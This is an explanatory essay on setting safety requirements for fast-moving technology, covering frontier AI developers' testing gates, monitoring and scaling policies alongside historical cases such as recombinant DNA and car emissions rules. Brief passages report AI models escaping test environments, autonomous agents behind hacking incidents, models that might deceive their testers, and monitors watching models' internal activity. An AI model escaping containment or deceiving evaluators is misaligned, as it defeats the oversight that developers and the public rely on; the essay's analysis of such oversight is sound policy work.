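# Building Safety Requirements into Fast-Moving Technology Development

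## Why is it hard to set safety requirements for a fast-moving technology?

Safety requirements are conditions that the makers of a technology must meet before they build, sell or use it. A car has to pass a crash test, and a new drug has to go through clinical trials. The people who write these requirements need to know what can go wrong, and they need enough power over the makers to change what they do. With a new technology, they rarely have both at once. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harms to write good rules. Later the harms are clearer, but by then businesses and their customers depend on the technology as it is, and changing it is expensive.

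In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy researcher David Collingridge described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until its makers have developed it extensively and many people use it. By then, it can still be controlled, but at greater expense, because suppliers have built factories for it, workers have trained on it, and other products depend on it staying as it is. Anyone who wants control to be both well informed and cheap has to learn about the harms sooner or keep the technology easy to change for longer.

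Law also moves more slowly than technology, a gap that scholars of law and technology call the pacing problem. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to make a single rule, and courts can be even slower. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block its start-up because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years. The fear was groundless, but a well-founded one would have faced the same wait. The gap leaves some problems under outdated rules and others with no rules at all.

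Lawmakers who could pass a law overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because they would not know what to require. Perfect foresight would solve that, but not the pacing problem if a bill still took five years to pass. The combination is worse when a technology spreads quickly. There may be a period when people know enough about a technology to regulate it well and can still change it easily, but the faster it spreads, the shorter that period is likely to be. If passing a law takes longer than that, ordinary lawmaking will be too late.

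### The dilemma in frontier AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has faced the dilemma as a developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. By his account, Anthropic already thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave on its own in dangerous ways, but it did not know what form these risks would take, how best to test for them or how to reduce them. A detailed law written then ran a high risk of creating pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei now wants binding tests, and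 worries that governments' first moves are at least a year behind the technology.

Stricter early laws would have bound Amodei's own company, Anthropic, so the argument for waiting suited it. But people with no AI model to sell have also had trouble keeping up with the technology, even when they were only describing it, which is much easier than regulating it. *A deal not worth making*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, points to an article by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl on why their annual International AI Safety Report needed an early update in 2025.

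### How developers make and use a frontier model

Development starts with pretraining. A developer trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights so that the next predictions are slightly better. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned.

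Further training turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests in this phase.

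The developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test what the model can do and how it behaves. METR, a nonprofit and one of the best-known outside evaluators, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its standard evaluation of a single model takes one to two weeks or more.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model, often begins well before the public sees the model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes Anthropic staff working with models the company had not released, from training runs that ended between July and October 2026. A requirement that applies only at release does not cover this period. After release, developers issue new versions, add tools such as a web browser, and allow more computing time for each answer. Any of these changes can give a model abilities that the earlier tests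 did not assess.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let users send in requests. They can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. The research group Epoch AI lists models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in this class. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge, pass it on, or train away its refusals. The developer cannot shut down those copies, and a court can only order the holders it can find to delete them. The same is true if the weights are stolen. Collingridge wrote of change that becomes expensive, but once weights are out, no amount of money can change every copy.

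### Misuse and misbehaviour

AI models can cause harm through misuse, when a person uses a model to do harm, or through misbehaviour, when a model does something harmful that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Amodei's early worries included biological weapons, a form of misuse, and dangerous autonomous conduct, a form of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour is no longer hypothetical, since The Indian Express notes that autonomous AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026.

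The distinction matters because a rule can deal well with one risk without addressing the other. Misuse requires a harmful user with access to the model. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards, which are measures that stop users from misusing a deployed model, such as a filter on requests and answers. A requirement that takes effect at release can prevent much of this misuse, as long as the weights stay secure. Misbehaviour can happen without a harmful user, including during testing or internal deployment, when the model may have wide access to the company's computers and a filter on customers' requests doesn't help. Requirements against misbehaviour therefore have to start earlier and call for other mitigations (measures that lower a risk), such as different training, monitoring what the model does, and limiting what it can access. Some abilities increase both risks. For example, a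 model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to a criminal and is also better equipped to break out of a test environment.

### How fast frontier models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is based on eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, quoted in The Indian Express).

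The direction of that result seems more certain than its size. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also guesses that AI itself accounts for a majority of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%. If so, a regulator who plans by last year's pace will tend to be late, because the technology is helping to speed up its own development. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

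The earlier rate was already fast. Epoch AI, using data that end in December 2025, found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent doubling seems to add to an earlier acceleration across the industry, although the two analyses cover different sets of models.

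METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model should succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the model can work alone. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR updated on November 20, 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

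*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, makes the same point with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI could finish were far shorter than benchmark trends imply. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could finish at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, so the argument does not directly refute METR's finding about that company. It is still a good reason not to assume that AI is improving at everything as fast as it is on benchmarks. But the abilities that matter most for safety rules may be among those improving faster. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and models have improved quickest on that kind of task.

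### Where to draw a line

One response to the information problem is to tie requirements to abilities instead of dates. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger mitigations become mandatory. The people who set it don't have to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, but they must be able to recognise it when it does, and the tests for this are becoming less reliable. In May 2026 METR warned that its time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

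The time-horizon scale for AI models is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed time horizons for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold step. A threshold set by extending a straight trend line could therefore take effect well before or well after the people who chose it expected.

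A developer can also pass a threshold without anyone being sure of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It reached no firmer conclusion about the threshold even though it had read the private version of the risk report and seen extensive internal data.

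### The basic choices

A government can forbid a technology until its makers prove it safe. Drug regulation comes close to this, and Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European pipeline. On that schedule, frontier models would be long obsolete before anyone could use them, and the public would go without their benefits in the meantime. A ban also keeps people from learning about some effects, which show up only in use. Amodei proposes a narrower approach, with independent tests for the largest models in four areas of risk and a government power to block the ones that fail.

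Regulators can instead permit the technology and repair the damage later. This preserves the technology's benefits and lets regulators base the rules on experience. But it leaves the first people harmed unprotected, and it works only if the damage can be repaired. An AI developer that has published a model's weights, for example, can't recall the copies people have downloaded the way a carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes.

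Developers can also proceed in stages, separated by gates that they may pass only if they meet stated safety conditions. This gives them information while the technology is still easy to change. Stages also slow development, and a small group of early users may never encounter a harm that is rare or requires a determined attacker.

Developers and governments can also set conditions in advance and let development continue until it meets them. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it will, can still agree on what should happen if it does. But they must guess correctly which abilities matter and set the conditions early enough to leave time to build and test a mitigation. They must also keep to a condition when it takes effect, even if a competitor is close behind. In a September 12 essay described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development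 amid slowdown calls*, Amodei urged slowing the technology itself. That would ease the pressure, but it depends on competitors slowing down too.

Most attempts to find a middle ground between banning frontier AI systems and fixing their problems later use one or more of three mechanisms. Staged release gives access to growing groups of users, with a decision between stages. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A conditional commitment is a promise that if the system can do X, mitigation Y must be in place.

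## What does building safety into development involve?

Staged release, safety cases and conditional commitments all depend on gates. A developer can put gates before a large training run, during the run, before its own staff use the model, before release, and after release. Choosing when to apply them raises Collingridge's dilemma again within a single project. Before training, the developer knows little about the model but can change almost anything. By release, it knows much more, but it has spent most of the money and customers may be waiting.

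### Before and during training

Before a training run there is no model to test, so staff assess the plan. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's report on current practice, describes researchers and safety assessors reviewing planned runs together to identify those likely to produce a big jump in ability. They consider the computing power, any changes in training method, and whether the company plans a major launch. Some developers skip the full assessment for runs below a set amount of computing power, unless the model specialises in something like biological sequences. When assessors expect a big jump, they may work out in advance how the model could cause harm. The developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, tighten security, make the run smaller or not start it.

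During a training run, assessors can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. They track benchmark scores and how well the model predicts specialised text, and a sudden jump is a reason to test more thoroughly. These early tests can mislead, because a model may fail a test that it would pass after further training. If further testing confirms a concern, the developer can restrict access to the model, strengthen security for the rest of the run, or stop the run.

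In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, adding detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Stopping is therefore the default, and nobody has to persuade an executive first. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

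OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for doing this.

### Before staff use the model

Before deploying a model internally, a developer needs to know whether it might misbehave with the access that staff will give it, and whether an insider could misuse the model. Companies are less strict about these checks than about those before release. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, explains that its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out its safety framework, "usually will" allow temporary internal use before staff have finished auditing the model's behaviour. The audit must follow within a reasonable period, but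 the model may have been writing the company's code for weeks by the time the audit finds a problem.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires measures against misuse only for external release. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires mitigations before internal uses that Google considers high-risk. Its requirements for protecting model weights start earlier and also cover further development.

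Model weights are worth protecting early because a thief who copies an unreleased model gets its abilities without the filters the developer planned to put around it. A safety check at release would not prevent that harm. A model's misbehaviour can also do harm before release, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that a model able to deceive its testers may undermine the assessment.

OpenAI's pause followed misbehaviour before release, in a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the incident with an unreleased OpenAI model, and reports that models from several developers had escaped their test environments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already recognised in principle that checking models only at release is not enough. It requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches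 a "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whatever the company's release plans. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or internal use in which models had access to tools.

### Release and afterwards

Developers do their most thorough testing before release. The approach that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one that they already consider safe. If the new model is clearly more capable, assessors can test it for a specific skill that attackers now lack, such as the laboratory technique that a novice would need to make a biological weapon. They can also simulate much of an attack, with and without the model's help, and measure the difference.

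Most developers keep the people who run these tests apart from the people who build the model, and some also separate the testers from whoever makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they also need approval from the board and a separate oversight trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. At this point the developer can add filters, limit who gets access, train the model further or delay the launch. Removing something the model learned in pretraining is much harder and may mean starting again.

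After release, developers watch how people use the model and test new versions. Google repeats its full assessment when a new version's added abilities undermine the earlier argument that the risk was acceptable. A developer that hosts its own model can tighten a filter within hours, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that releasing first and correcting later works mainly for harms that build up gradually and offers little protection against sudden, severe ones.

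### How early must the warning come?

Lead time is how long it takes to build and test a mitigation once the need for it is known. A developer that starts building only when a model becomes dangerous will have no mitigation throughout the lead time. The trigger for starting work therefore needs to be at a lower level of ability, and the faster the ability is growing, the lower the trigger needs to be.

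In an example with invented numbers, a dangerous ability doubles every 4 months, and the mitigation takes 6 months to build. The developer tests every 3 months, and each test takes 1 month. In the worst case, the model passes the trigger just after a test has begun. The next test starts 3 months later, its result arrives a month after that, and the mitigation is ready after another 6 months. The trigger must therefore come 10 months before the danger point. Ten months is 2.5 doublings, and 2 to the power of 2.5 is about 5.7, so the trigger must be set about 5.7 times below the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every 2 months, the same 10 months contain five doublings, and the factor is 32.

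In general the factor is 2^(L/d), where d is the doubling time and L is the sum of the testing interval, the time a test takes, and the time to build the mitigation. The table shows what happens when the developer in the example changes one thing at a time.

| Illustrative case | Months of warning needed | Factor if ability doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
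| Original example | 10 | 5.7 | 32 |
| Tests every 6 months | 13 | 9.5 | 91 |
| A new test always starting | 7 | 3.4 | 11 |
| Mitigation built in advance | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Building the mitigation in advance helps far more than testing constantly. It also avoids the false alarms that come with very early triggers. A trigger at one thirty-second of the dangerous level would go off for many harmless models, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. But building in advance means spending money on a danger that may never arrive, or may take a form the mitigation doesn't fit.

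The arithmetic also works only if assessors can measure the ability on an even scale, and William Fithian's analysis of METR's time horizons gives reason to doubt that they can. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer but dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining in its Responsible Scaling Policy that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

Google still uses a "safety buffer" but does not put a number on it. It sets "alert thresholds" designed to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it can test more often or move the thresholds if progress shrinks the buffer. But it leaves open whether to choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches the critical level. If it chooses that late and the mitigations take months to build, the early warning is wasted. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind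 would put development or release on hold if mitigations were not ready in time, or take other steps such as more precise testing.

### How often do developers test?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of tests among the things these policies usually set out. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a full assessment after three months of improvements since the last one. In October 2024 the company changed this to six months of such improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. It had found that the three-month schedule led staff to run tests often instead of making them better.

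Effective compute combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the training method. In an example in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a developer that triples both increases effective compute ninefold. If that took a year, a fourfold increase would take about 7.6 months. If progress then doubled in speed, to 81-fold in a year, the same fourfold increase would take about 3.8 months. An interval based on effective compute therefore shortens automatically when development speeds up, unlike one based on calendar dates. But it misses a model that improves without much extra computing, so the six-month limit is a useful backstop.

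Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misbehaviour or from automating research, than those it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. Google schedules its tests mainly around events. It does a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model and lighter checks after a later round of training.

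The time that tests take limits how short a schedule can be. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days and tests for specific dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks if nothing unexpected turns up. Simulated attacks take much more work. In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The example above allows one month for testing, which is optimistic for the kind of evidence that would settle the question.

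### What requirements change inside a company

In the same announcement, Anthropic describes its original policy as an internal "forcing function". If a launch depends on a safeguard, people whose main job isn't safety have a reason to help build it. The company credits this pressure with its filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, part of the stricter protections that it activated in May 2025. This account is plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own policy, and nobody can observe what it would have built without one. The company also says that the pressure failed for the protections required for more capable models. Those protections would have had to stop the best state-backed hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible", and staff have little to work towards when their company has no way of meeting a requirement.

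Safety requirements also create jobs and move staff between roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure that safety work has enough resources, review major contracts and investigate reports that the company has broken its policy. At OpenAI, stricter security in summer 2026 required substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, while much of the other work on its new model, Astra, stayed paused.

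Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published safety goals with target dates, and it reports on whether it meets them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) records a mixed first eight months:

- It met one goal almost three months early. The company wanted an internal method for getting past its biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the outsiders it pays to try. In 24 comparisons, its automated system beat the best human attempt 23 times and tied once.
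- It moved a deadline for studying extreme security measures from May to September, because it had put the staff on more ordinary security improvements. It then judged the goal "broadly achieved", although it had done little on physical security.
- It retired a goal on keeping its models in line with its published principles. A check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and the company had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had planned.

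A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left out the last two. But Anthropic chooses the goals, grades them and can retire them, and missing one doesn't stop a launch. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the roadmap as a list of non-binding goals meant to compensate for changes that included dropping a commitment to pause. GovAI's staff at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, though they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing mitigation. The new goals are easier to check than the old requirements for future models, but Anthropic can also abandon them more easily.

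### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft tried something similar with software security two decades earlier, and that effort produced before-and-after numbers. In 2002 it sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that work on the forthcoming Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped during the course. The company then made the effort permanent as the Security Development Lifecycle, which launched in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

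*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), written by two of the company's security specialists, explains how the process worked. Each product team got an adviser from a central security team at the planning stage. During design, the product team listed what attackers might want and how they could reach it. Programmers then used tools that scanned their code for known mistakes or fed it malformed data to see what broke. Once the features were complete, the team reviewed the code again. Two to six months before the software was finished, the central team did its own final review. After release, engineers traced reported flaws back to their causes and improved the tools and training.

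Lipner and Howard did not rely on the final review to find flaws, and their team considered the analysis of threats at the design stage the most valuable part of the process. If attack tests during the final review found many flaws, the right response was to return to the earlier work that had let them through, as well as to fix the flaws found.

Microsoft reported that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000, which it had built without the process. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a similar drop, from 62 security bulletins for the older system to 24 for the newer one. Over the first 320 days, Microsoft counted 40 serious bulletins for Windows 2000 and 9 for Windows Server 2003, a 78% drop.

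All of these figures come from Microsoft, which also judged how serious each flaw was and rated the Windows 2000 bulletins in retrospect. They compare one product with its successor, so they can't separate the effect of the process from the effects of other changes. The number of flaws found also depends partly on how hard people looked. Lipner and Howard thought it too early for conclusive claims. And a safer product did not make every system built with it safe. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Talks up SDL* (2008) reports that in 2008 attackers broke into thousands of web servers running Microsoft software using SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. SQL injection usually exploits a mistake in the website's own code, which Microsoft's customers had written.

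The case is good evidence that a large company can slow down a flagship product for safety and benefit from doing so. It is weaker evidence about AI. By 2002, security engineers knew many of the programming mistakes that let attackers in, and could build tools to search for them. AI developers have no comparable list of what causes misbehaviour, and they can't scan a model's code for those causes because no one writes its behaviour line by line.

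### What if the requirements are wrong?

Amodei's objection that early laws could create paperwork and miss the real dangers also applies to requirements a company sets for itself, and Anthropic's history supports this. In 2023, Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would need stricter protections. A year later, it concluded that this ability, at the level it had been considering, didn't require them, and made reaching that level a reason for further testing instead. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often.

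In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for adopting early safety requirements even though they will often be wrong. He points out that mature risk management took decades to develop in other industries, so waiting for it would mean either halting AI for a very long time or letting it proceed unrestricted. AI companies already sell limited products before they fully understand them, see what goes wrong and improve them, and Karnofsky wants them to treat safety commitments the same way. On this view, critics should worry less about whether a first version is rigorous and more about whether companies keep revising it and resolve the questions they have left open. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest,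 through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The argument is strongest where trying a requirement reveals its faults quickly. Anthropic took about a year to learn that testing every three months was a bad use of its assessors' time, and probably wouldn't have learned it from a longer planning process. But while a product team hears from unhappy customers every day, a safeguard against a rare catastrophe can be inadequate for years without anyone noticing. The steady feedback is about cost and delay, so revisions will tend to loosen requirements unless someone outside the company presses for stricter ones.

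It can also be hard to tell whether a company has corrected a safety requirement or relaxed one it could not meet. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed their security requirements so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. The company's stated reason, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, was that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from a few employees who might steal the weights. That reason is sensible, but a company that could not meet its own standard in time might have made the same change.

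Governments can't revise their rules so easily. Karnofsky notes that every change to a law means a new political fight, and that an agency is hard to abolish once it exists. He suggests laws that require companies to publish their risk management practices and submit to outside audits, but leave the details to the companies. He also suggests government institutes that start with advisory powers and gain or lose authority depending on how well they perform. If a legislature had written Anthropic's 2023 testing schedule into law, it would have needed to pass another law to correct it a year later.

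## What did earlier fast-moving technologies try?

Regulators in other fields have also had to write safety rules before they understood the danger, and some could correct their rules much more easily than others. In genetics, scientists stopped some of their own experiments, then resumed them under precautions that depended on the risk. The US Congress ordered carmakers to meet pollution limits that no car on the market could meet. American drug regulators let patients have some medicines early if the makers agreed to finish testing them later. British research funders required a small outdoor experiment to pass a review before it could go ahead, and the experiment never took place.

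### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into a bacterium, which copied the new DNA as it multiplied. They mostly used *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. An escaped laboratory strain might therefore spread its new genes widely, but nobody knew how likely this was.

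In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists, several of whom worked with recombinant DNA themselves, proposed a voluntary pause on some experiments. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers everywhere not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee acknowledged that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

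In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the pause. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. For the least risky experiments, laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench were enough. The riskiest needed air locks, exit showers and filtered exhaust air. The scientists put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They also agreed to start with strict precautions and revise the risk ratings up or down as they learned more.

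The most useful idea at Asilomar was to weaken the bacteria so that they could not survive outside the laboratory, which would make a leak matter much less. Participants expected such strains to be available soon, so scientists could use the pause to work on a mitigation as well as to think.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected research in the United States, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated high-security laboratory. Biological containment for *E. coli* ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain, to EK3, a weakened strain confirmed to be safe by tests in animals or people as well as in the laboratory. Every permitted experiment with *E. coli*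 needed a level on both scales. By January 1977, NIH had certified a few systems at EK2 but nobody had submitted one for EK3, so experiments that required EK3 had to wait. Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use today.

NIH could enforce the guidelines only through its grants. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, explains that other federal agencies soon imposed the guidelines on the researchers they funded, and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

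The guidelines called for a review at least once a year, but NIH had not set up a procedure for changing them. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. This was partly because the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain was to cause an epidemic. Yet the rules stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. During that time NIH held two rounds of public hearings, and opponents, who had moved from challenging the science to challenging the procedure, took it to court. One lawsuit sought to stop all the research, and another tried to block an experiment designed to measure the risk.

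The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and included a procedure for further changes, with public notice, an open committee meeting and a decision by the director. Revisions then came quickly. In January 1980 NIH relaxed containment for many experiments with the standard strain, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed that year to make the guidelines voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines are still in use. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) puts routine cloning in the standard strain in a lightly regulated category, unless the DNA comes from more dangerous organisms.

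The feared epidemic never came, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one, because by 1982, Johnson reports, many people thought the early estimates of risk had been too high. The case is better evidence that scientists can stop work for a while, and that an agency can loosen a strict rule once it has a procedure for doing so. It doesn't show that the same agency could have tightened a lax rule against the wishes of the people it funded. Fredrickson issued the 1976 guidelines before completing an environmental review that the law arguably required, in part because scientists were already becoming less willing to follow the voluntary limits agreed at Asilomar.

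### Car emissions

American officials had long assumed that they could require a pollution control only once someone was selling it. In the 1950s, a lawyer for Los Angeles County advised that any earlier requirement would be void. Carmakers therefore had little reason to perfect such devices, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay them.

In the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970, Congress set a requirement before the technology to meet it was ready. New cars for the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models, by any means the makers could find. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls this a technology-forcing standard, meaning one that companies can meet only with technology that has worked in experiments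 or pilot projects but isn't yet ready for wide commercial use. The requirement took effect on a set date, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced it. A company could not sell a model that the agency had not certified.

Congress also let carmakers apply for a single one-year suspension. The EPA could grant it only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith to comply, the company had shown that the technology was not available, and an independent study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated otherwise.

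Henry Ford II warned that the timetable would force the "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", Time's *Environment* reported in 1972. Several companies applied for the extra year that spring, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling on appeal, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the agency had data on 500 test vehicles, but only one had met the limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles for which the law required cars to meet them. Ruckelshaus had relied on a prediction made by adjusting the companies' results for differences in fuel, wear and testing methods.

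The judges agreed that he could rely on predictions and did not have to wait for a finished product. But they sent the case back for better reasoning because they thought wrongly refusing a suspension would do more damage than wrongly granting one.

In his second decision, on April 11, 1973, Ruckelshaus granted carmakers the extra year but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). The California limits would force carmakers to fit every new passenger car sold there with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Ruckelshaus feared that if companies put converters into every model at once, a shortage of parts or a fault in assembly could disrupt the economy.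 Introducing converters in stages, starting with California, would let companies find such problems while production was still small.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

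Even the interim national limits were 83% below the emissions of a car without controls. More than four in five new American cars of the 1975 model year had a converter, up from none the year before, though Ruckelshaus had expected most models outside California to meet the limits without one. One likely reason is that the earlier controls changed how the engine burned fuel, which the National Research Council says had hurt performance and fuel economy. A converter instead cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine.

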